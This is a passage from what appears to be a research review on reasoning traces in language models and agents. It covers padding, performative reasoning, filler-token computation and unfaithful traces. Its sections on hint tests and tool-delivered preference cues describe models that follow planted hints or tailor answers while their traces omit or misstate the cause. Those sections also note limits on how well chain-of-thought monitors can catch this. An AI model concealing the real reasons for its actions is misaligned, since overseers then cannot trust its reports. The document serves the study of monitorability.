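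The judge reads the whole run and quotes every passage that could be deleted without changing the outcome. Copying out the rule that basic economy tickets are not refundable counts as restated text, but writing that this booking is basic economy and so not refundable does not count as waste, because it applies the rule to the booking. The judge is not told whether the run succeeded. Across runs, it marked about 18% of the agents' output as waste, and for nearly every model most of that was detours.

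### Deleting the marked text

The deletion tests used Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the only one of the six in the study that exposes its full reasoning. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents have to work with many unfamiliar tools.

In the first test, a judge read the agent's new reasoning on every turn and marked restated text and padding. The researchers removed the marked text and had the model write its reply and tool call again from the remaining reasoning.

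| Reasoning deleted on each turn | SWE-bench issues solved | MCP-Atlas tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restated text and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Over 40% of the reasoning could be removed with little or no loss. However, the agent kept more than four fifths of its successes with no reasoning at all, so a lot of reasoning can be deleted on these tasks regardless of which parts the judge marks. Deleting the same amount at random would be a useful comparison.

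The model also wrote its full trace before the judge cut it, so the deleted text may have shaped the sentences that remained, as it may have in the four-in-a-row experiment.

A second test looked at the next action instead of the final result. Zeng and colleagues deleted marked text from earlier turns and had the model write the next turn 16 times with that text and 16 times without it. They measured the difference between two actions a and b by comparing the sets of tokens in them, T(a) and T(b):

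d(a, b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

The distance is 0 if the two actions use the same tokens and 1 if they have none in common. A turn counted as changed if the two groups of 16 differed by significantly more than the variation within each group would explain.

| Deleted from earlier turns | SWE-bench turns changed | MCP-Atlas turns changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked waste | 3.0% | 10.5% |
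| All reasoning | 25.0% | 37.9% |

The threshold for significance was p < 0.05, so up to 5% of turns could count as changed even if the deletion had no effect. The 3.0% on SWE-bench is within that range, but the 10.5% on MCP-Atlas is not. When the researchers pooled all the SWE-bench turns, they detected a shift, but it was only 1.8% as large as the ordinary variation between samples. Even deleting all the earlier reasoning made no detectable difference on most turns. This is consistent with the result from the file-lock task, where old traces mattered little because the agent still had the full history of events.

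In the third test, the researchers deleted strict waste from everything before a chosen point and let the agent finish the task. On SWE-bench, the deletion did not change the share of issues solved at any of the three points they tried. On MCP-Atlas, deletion after the second or third turn did not lower success, but deletion after the first turn lowered it from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all nine going the same way would be 1 in 256.

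Some of the text that the judge marked in the first turn was therefore useful. Deleting the same text later caused no loss, which suggests that it was useful only early on. A restated request may help the agent choose its second action but be unnecessary afterward.

### More effort and more interaction

Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi-K3 at four levels of reasoning effort. It solved 69.7% of tasks at low effort and 78.4% at high effort. Maximum effort used many more tokens with no measurable improvement, and 81% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

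The judge still rated about 66% of the reasoning at maximum effort as useful work. On tasks that the agent solved at both high and maximum effort, the share of waste hardly changed (23.7% at high, 24.9% at maximum). Checking a correct repair a second time does not change the result, but the agent could not have predicted that beforehand.

Kimi-K3 took more turns at higher effort on SWE-bench. On customer service tasks, it took about the same number and reasoned more between them. If thinking were replacing action, the number of turns would be expected to fall. At higher effort, the share of its reasoning that derived conclusions from information already available fell or stayed about the same on every set of tasks, while more of the reasoning went to looking things up, interpreting results, checking work or recovering from errors. On SWE-bench, checking work increased the most.

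This is evidence against treating a long trace as a sign that an agent is avoiding its environment, and it is consistent with o1's slightly lower overthinking score at high effort. But it comes from one model, and the small Qwen system that Żywot and colleagues studied made less than half as many tool calls with thinking on as with it off. Trace length also depends on the harness. Kimi-K3 wrote over four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another on the same tasks and at the same effort setting.

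### Answers available before the trace states them

A trace can also be unnecessary because the model has its answer before it finishes writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this performative reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that often take several steps.

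The researchers used three methods to predict each model's final answer from the trace so far. The first was a probe that read the model's activations. It had to combine activations from many tokens, because a linear probe on single tokens did little better than chance. The second was forced answering, in which the model had to choose an option at once. In the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and reported which answer the trace had reached, if any.

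On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before the reader could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

The performativity rate measures this contrast as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy over the course of the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 100%, a gain of 0.15, while the reader's rises from 45% to 100%, a gain of 0.55, the rate is 0.40. A rate near zero means that the answer becomes readable in the text at the same pace as it does inside the model.

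| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe against reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer against reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning is much more performative on the easy questions than on the hard ones. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, and a fair amount of its reasoning on hard questions also seems performative. The rate can miss a delay. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero, even though the text lagged behind the model. This is not much of a worry for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, because the methods also started at similar levels.

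Boppana and colleagues also tested how much of a trace they could skip. On MMLU-Redux, they stopped R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half of the tokens and kept the same share of the accuracy. Their abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. These results suggest that even on hard questions, R1 often keeps writing after the probe can predict its answer.

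Reasoning text can still change the answer after the probe reaches high confidence. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, the trace discussed the difference between the versions. The model changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. In a contrasting example about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

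In larger models, the final answer was also easier to read early in the reasoning, probably because these models can recall more. A large model's reasoning may therefore be mostly performative on a benchmark that requires real deliberation from a small one.

### Backtracking and doubt

A model that only performed its reasoning might write "wait" whether or not it was uncertain. To check this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These traces had 2.0 marked steps per hundred, compared with 4.5 in the others.

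Backtracking therefore tends to appear where the model is uncertain. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that only halves.

The timing is less clear. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider shortly after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B, the written doubt tended to come before the jump. The pattern also changed with the length of the time window. Written doubt is some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but poor evidence that it is changing its mind at that moment.

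### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Probes show when an answer becomes available, but not which steps contribute to it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step by making small random changes to its numbers and having the model answer immediately. They compare the model's confidence in its original final answer, y, with the step intact and with the step altered. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

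N = P(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

S = P(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures whether the model's answer depends on the step, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to that answer when the earlier text is wrong. S is important because traces often repeat a result, and altering one copy may have no effect if the model can use another.

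Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In some cases, a correct check followed an altered calculation, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Decorative steps were mixed in with steps that mattered, so a reader can't avoid them by skipping one part of the trace.

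Like other forced-answer tests, this one can miss indirect effects, so a step that sets up the solution could score close to zero. Deleting the low-scoring steps together partly checks for this. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron-3-Super-120B's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened this way. On MATH, its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is 33%.) This goes beyond most deletion tests because the trained model no longer wrote the deleted text. However, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 76% to 87%, so the training probably changed more than the length of its reasoning.

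In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar distinction inside Qwen3-4B. The model had to judge whether requests for music playlists broke a policy on harm or hate. The researchers found a direction in its activations that separated unsafe requests from safe ones, then measured how closely each reasoning step aligned with that direction. When they inserted flawed reasoning halfway through a trace, the change in alignment was brief in easy cases but lasted several steps in hard ones.

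This resembles the split between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, but the two studies define difficulty differently. Li and colleagues classed a case as hard if flawed reasoning made the model's answer worse. We would expect a lasting internal change in such cases because the researchers selected them for their sensitivity to the inserted text. The experiment illustrates how a sentence's influence can persist, but it is not independent evidence that traces affect answers more on difficult questions.

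### Length and difficulty

If models wrote only the reasoning a problem required, harder problems should produce longer traces. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* with mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly as the number of operations that A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, needed to solve them. They trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch to reproduce the steps of A* and then give the route.

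The training set contained 500,000 mazes from one generator. The model found a valid route through 80% of new mazes from that generator, and the length of its traces roughly tracked the difficulty. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a generator with a different style. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, the simplest case, and sometimes kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends more on how closely a problem resembles the training data than on how hard it is.

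The empty grids were easy for A*, but this model's training data contained none, and it failed on almost all of them. Its long traces on them look more like a failure to generalise than padding on a problem it had already solved. The model was also trained only to imitate an algorithm, without the broad training of a commercial system.

Trace length follows problem difficulty better in large models. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions in mathematics and science get longer traces, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones tend to be better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes competition problems on which R1's accuracy rises with the length of its reasoning up to a point, then falls. A long trace is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard, and even weaker evidence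 that the model needed all of the text.

### How training could produce padding

Boppana and colleagues suggest that models write too much because developers train them mainly on outcomes. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers should be relevant, truthful, brief and clear. Relevant and accurate reasoning helps a model reach the right answer, so rewarding right answers encourages it. But a model that has already found the answer gets the same reward if it writes another 500 words about it.

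Some training methods may also favour length directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, wrote longer and longer responses during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same question. An attempt i with reward Rᵢ and length |oᵢ| contributes to training with this weight on each token:

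weight = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) × |oᵢ|)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group of attempts. Suppose two wrong attempts both score −1 before the division by length. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 if the attempt has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less strongly, and wrong answers can get longer. Among correct attempts, training favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more reinforcement.

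Liu and colleagues created Dr. GRPO by removing the divisions by length and standard deviation from GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each method. Responses got longer as rewards rose under both. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after improvement had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting performance. This suggests that the GRPO formula caused some of the growth in length, in addition to the growth that accompanied learning.

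They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already produced phrases such as "wait" and "aha". Reinforcement learning made these phrases more frequent, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

Later papers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces it to spreading one reward evenly over all the tokens in a response, and agrees that people have mistaken longer wrong answers for better reasoning. But in *R²PO* (2026), further GRPO training lengthened wrong answers to grade-school problems by only 14 tokens on average, from 281 to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong attempts roughly cancel out under GRPO. It finds a stronger bias in a related method, GSPO, but responses become shorter with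 that method.

The bias does not explain padding in agents very well. It should lengthen failed attempts and shorten successful ones, yet a larger share of Kimi-K3's reasoning was waste in successful runs than in failed ones. The lack of any penalty for extra text fits this result better. To test that explanation properly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without a length penalty, then repeat the deletion tests.

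### Meaningless text that helps a model compute

Text that means nothing to a reader can still help a model, because it adds positions where the model can compute. Early experiments found that dots in place of reasoning did not help ordinary language models, but Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2025 that some recent models benefit from such filler.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same in open-weight models. They gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, followed by dots or a counting sequence, and made it answer immediately. The filler raised its accuracy from 54% to 72% on problems that required adding a given number to a recalled one, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% when the model had to recall both numbers. Filler placed before the problem did not help.

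Parts of the calculation were also readable from the activations at the dots. In the atomic number questions, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues replaced its activations at the dots with those from a different question. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots were the same for both questions, so the difference had to lie in the activations. On the systems of equations, the computation looked like the model's usual single pass spread over more positions, rather than a written derivation, in which each result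 appears just before the model writes it down.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested thirteen models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The filler did not help every model, and it helped far less than written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication of four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only on multiplication, and Qwen3-235B did not improve on either.

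Some of the gains may not come from work on the question. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from using any earlier tokens, including the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention. But filler can also support a specific hidden step. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever a product was odd, filler raised its success on those problems from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its other answers less accurate.

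These results make it harder to explain why performance falls when reasoning is deleted, because the agent may have lost useful positions for computation as well as useful words. Dots made no difference to the small models in the file-lock task, but a larger agent could respond differently. Replacing the marked text in Kimi-K3's first turn with filler of the same length would show which loss lowered its success on MCP-Atlas. This ambiguity barely affects the SWE-bench result, because Kimi-K3 solved as many issues after losing both the words and the positions in 41% of its reasoning.

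## Stated reasons that differ from the real causes

Padding wastes money, but a trace that gives the wrong reason for an action can mislead the people who rely on it. In unfaithful rationalisation, the trace gives a plausible reason and omits the factor that led to the choice, such as the limit on tool calls in the rounding example. Performative reasoning differs because it concerns when a model settles on its choice, not what caused it. The reasons that Qwen3-4B invented for steered tool calls are closer to unfaithful rationalisation, but researchers had imposed those calls by altering the model's activations. A hint in the prompt can influence a model without such intervention.

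### Planting a hint

Nobody knows all the causes of a model's choice, so researchers add a known one and check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always came first. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the first option on a new question as a result. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models' explanations never mentioned the order, and when the first option was wrong, the explanations still justified it in detail.

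In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) takes the current form of the test from Chen, Benton and colleagues, who applied it to reasoning models in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to use hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

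Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it. Young sets the other cases aside.
4. A classifier checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

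One hint says that a Stanford professor favours the option, and another that the model chose it in an earlier conversation. Others place the option in a tag labelled as the answer key, say that the automatic grader expects it, or say that it comes from unauthorised access to the answers. (A sixth moves the option to first place, which a classifier that reads only the trace can't judge well.)

The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the 10,276 answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the hosted model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

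The third step compares one run with another, so some of the changed answers may be due to chance. This matters most for hints that rarely change the answer. The claim about an earlier conversation changed the answer in only 11% of runs, compared with 54% for the unauthorised answer. It also had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 36%, perhaps partly because the model had not followed the hint in some of those runs.

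Young also searched the traces and final replies for words related to the hint, which appeared in about 88% of traces but only 29% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but a reply to a multiple-choice question may leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

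### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The acknowledgement rate also depends on the classifier. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces three ways. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74% of them. When a panel of three models also judged the traces where the search found nothing, the figure rose to 83%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found acknowledgements in 70%.

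| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer-key tag | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The models almost always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half of the traces as treating the professor's opinion as a reason. The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Sonnet. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and a trace that names the hint may still misrepresent how much the hint affected the answer.

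### What a missing mention proves

If a hint changed the answer, a trace that omits the hint is an incomplete account of the causes, but the steps in the trace may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any short verbal account has to leave something out.

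Researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the answers that a hint had influenced came with traces that a judge model marked as not mentioning the hint. The researchers then replaced those traces with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the models had been using some of the traces that the judge had marked.

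They also divided the hint's effect into two parts. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(question, hinted trace) − p(question, original trace)

The hinted trace is the one the model wrote when its prompt contained the hint. In an invented example, p is 10% with the plain question and the original trace. Adding the hint to the question raises p to 25%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Keeping the plain question but swapping in the hinted trace raises p to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points.

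When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, so the trace carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. When a tag gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits a model that takes the answer from the tag and then justifies it. When the hint was subtler, with black squares beside the suggested option, the indirect effect was generally larger. By contrast, the traces that Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, produced with the tag made the hinted answer less likely.

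An indirect effect shows that a trace influences the answer, but not that it gives the real reasons for it. A trace with invented reasons for the hinted answer would also have an indirect effect, and so would a trace that simply stated the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points to a clearer sign of unfaithfulness, where someone who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer. Evidence from inside the model is better still. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites an Anthropic study that traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, but the computation behind the answer was different.

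Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model that leaves out a hint would mention it in another attempt. Under the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for the tag and black-square hints. The researchers interpret the increase with more attempts as a sign that the traces are incomplete, since a model that never represented the hint as a reason should not start mentioning it. But someone monitoring an agent usually has only one trace per action.

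Their judge model was also poor at detecting mentions, with 36% precision and 31% recall compared with human labels. They repeated the tests that removed or altered reasoning, this time using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

### Preferences that arrive through a tool

The emails, notes and web pages that an agent reads through its tools can influence it, as can the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models disclose influences from tools less often than influences from the user's message. The researchers wrote 5,000 prompts with a cue to the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and 100 prompts without one. They put the same cue text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool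 call that they had already placed in the conversation. The cue either summarized the preference or gave raw material, such as a series of emails, from which the model had to infer it.

Fifteen open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters answered each prompt three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged separately whether each answer took the user's side and whether its trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Requiring a stated decision is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the cue.

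All fifteen models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. Among answers that matched the user's preference, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision less often for raw material than for summaries.

OLMo's large gap is less alarming than it looks, because few of its answers followed cues from tools in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often an answer matched the preference without a stated decision:

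unstated adoption = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that match the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose traces state the decision. This rate was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

In one case, a user wants arguments for a public meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees. A tool returns old messages in which the user asks about volunteering with refugees and is angry that the United States abandoned its Afghan allies. GPT-OSS-120B writes in its trace that "we should be balanced", then produces a one-sided case for accepting the refugees. When the old messages are conservative, it stresses the costs instead. In the first trace, the model never states that the user has a view, but it plans to use "evidence from other places like Cleveland", an example from the old messages. The messages seem to have shaped the trace, though the model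 doesn't give them as a reason.

Some of the unstated adoption may be coincidence. Each issue has two sides, so an answer can match the user's preference even if the cue had no effect, and there would then be no decision to report in the trace. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without a cue. But if cues from tools influence fewer answers, a larger share of the matches will be coincidental, and unstated adoption will rise even if the models are just as open about following cues. Across all models, 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's preference, with the lowest figure for raw material from tools.

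Formatting does not explain the gap. When the researchers put the summary in the user's message but marked it up like a retrieved profile, the gap remained in 14 of the 15 models. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap in seven of them and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because the models more often adopted cues in the user's message without saying so.

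The traces also gave a monitor little help. GPT-5.6 Luna read conversations from eight of the models and estimated how much each model had tailored its answers to the user. With access to the traces, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73. That access raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

### When a task needs the trace

Tailoring an answer to a political preference may not take much reasoning, so the models in this study may not have needed their traces. Gema and colleagues point out that the results could differ on tasks that exceed a model's opaque serial depth, where the model has to do some of its reasoning in the trace.

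Hint tests can miss this because a model that is told the answer doesn't need to work it out. If the hint instead gave the answer as the result of a long calculation, the model might never mention the hint, but it would probably have to write out the calculation, and a monitor could notice that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, states its position in the title of an August 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Gema and colleagues list the post among the studies that use more complex hints.

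Zaman and Srivastava, like METR, reply that a trace can omit a cause and still contain computation that the model needs for a hard task. This is some reassurance for people who monitor agents, because a harmful plan with many dependent steps is harder to carry out without writing some of them down. It is less reassuring about simple choices, such as whether to run one more test, because an agent can make those without writing out any reasoning. Its trace may then only report a choice that it could have made without the trace.

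### Conclusions that do not follow from the reasoning

Even when a trace contains the relevant considerations, the agent may not act on them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, June 2026) studied this with models that played Texas Hold'em poker. It separates the step from the reasoning to a stated decision and the step from that decision to the action.

The second step looked unreliable or almost perfect depending on how Wang measured it. In one method, Wang searched the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the agent's decision. In the other, Wang asked the agent to state its decision on a separate, labelled line. The table shows how often the action contradicted the decision.

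| Model | Decision inferred from prose | Decision read from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

The search does badly because players discuss moves that they don't make. If an agent decides to raise but adds that it would be "best to call" against a stronger opponent, the search records a call. It also found no decision at all in about half of Haiku's responses. Haiku's two figures seem to come from different runs, to judge by their confidence intervals, so Flash-Lite offers the cleaner comparison. (DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately, which left almost no prose to search.)

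The low rates show that agents do what they say they will do, but not that the earlier reasoning mattered. The label comes just before the action, so the agent only has to repeat it.

To examine the first step, Wang gave the agents a rule and had them write out their working. They had to estimate their equity (their chance of winning the hand) and the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the resulting pot). The rule was to fold if the equity was lower than the pot odds, raise if it was higher by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and copied out the rule, which required a raise. It called instead, citing its hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

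Wang could classify 653 of Haiku's errors. In 38% of them, Haiku's estimate of equity was well off, and another 29% were borderline. In the remaining 33%, its estimates were reasonable but its decision broke the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only 8% of its errors. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the share of all its decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

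Almost all of Haiku's departures from the rule were cautious, which Wang interprets as a habit of hedging. But the test makes cautious departures likely, since the only alternatives to raising are more cautious. The rule also came from the prompt and is a crude poker strategy. In the example, Haiku stated its reason for overriding the rule, and that may well have been its real reason, so its trace was inconsistent but not necessarily unfaithful.

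### Right answers after invalid steps

Models also sometimes reach the right answer through steps that don't support it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's reasoning unfaithful if the available evidence does not support its steps. This differs from misreporting the cause of an action, because a model may accurately report the bad reasoning that led it to act.

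Checking every step of an ordinary trace is difficult. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this difficulty by using iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems for which a program has a full record of how the quantities depend on each other. One problem gives facts about the animals in a salt marsh and asks how many organs they have in total. All arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

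The program accepts a trace if it passes four checks. Every name must already be defined, every step must use exactly the quantities it depends on, the arithmetic must be right, and the last step must define the quantity in the question. In the salt marsh, there are 21 manatees, and each has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). A trace that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea still gets the right number of organs per manatee, because both numbers are 21. The step is invalid, but someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

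Puduppully and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after training on valid traces | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Share of those answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Correct answers after training on partly scrambled traces | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
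| Correct answers after training on other problems' traces | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Correct answers after training without traces | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

At 23 operations, 750 of 2,376 correct answers followed an invalid trace. About half of those traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, and the program rejected them only because they did not match the problem. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. The program could not parse the trace in 352 cases, some of which may have contained sound reasoning.

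The scrambled traces show that text can help a model without being a valid argument. The researchers shuffled the words in the first tenth of each training trace's sentences, rounded up to a whole number of sentences. The model learned to produce similar scrambled openings, so none of its traces passed the checks. It was still as accurate as the model trained on valid traces.

Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured whether traces were valid, not whether the traces recorded the computation behind an answer. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones and learned only one kind of problem. The result is most relevant to agents in unfamiliar situations, because traces that were almost always valid on familiar problems became much less reliable on longer ones, although the models had no incentive to hide anything.

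### Computing well and reporting badly

The models trained on other problems' traces correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations, even though everything they wrote before the answer belonged to a different problem. They must have computed the answers in their activations, so their traces were useless as reports of that computation.

An agent could have an accurate world model and report it just as badly, as in the invented case where the activations represented a failing test but the trace predicted a pass. A hint test would not assess that prediction, because it checks only whether the trace acknowledges a planted cause. In most of these experiments, the model had to answer a question or follow a preference and had no environment to predict.

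Unfaithful traces are not evidence for a hidden world model either, because a model that copies an answer from a tag and invents a justification may not have simulated anything. To find out whether an agent has a world model, researchers have to test its predictions and activations, as Vafa and colleagues and then Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi models.
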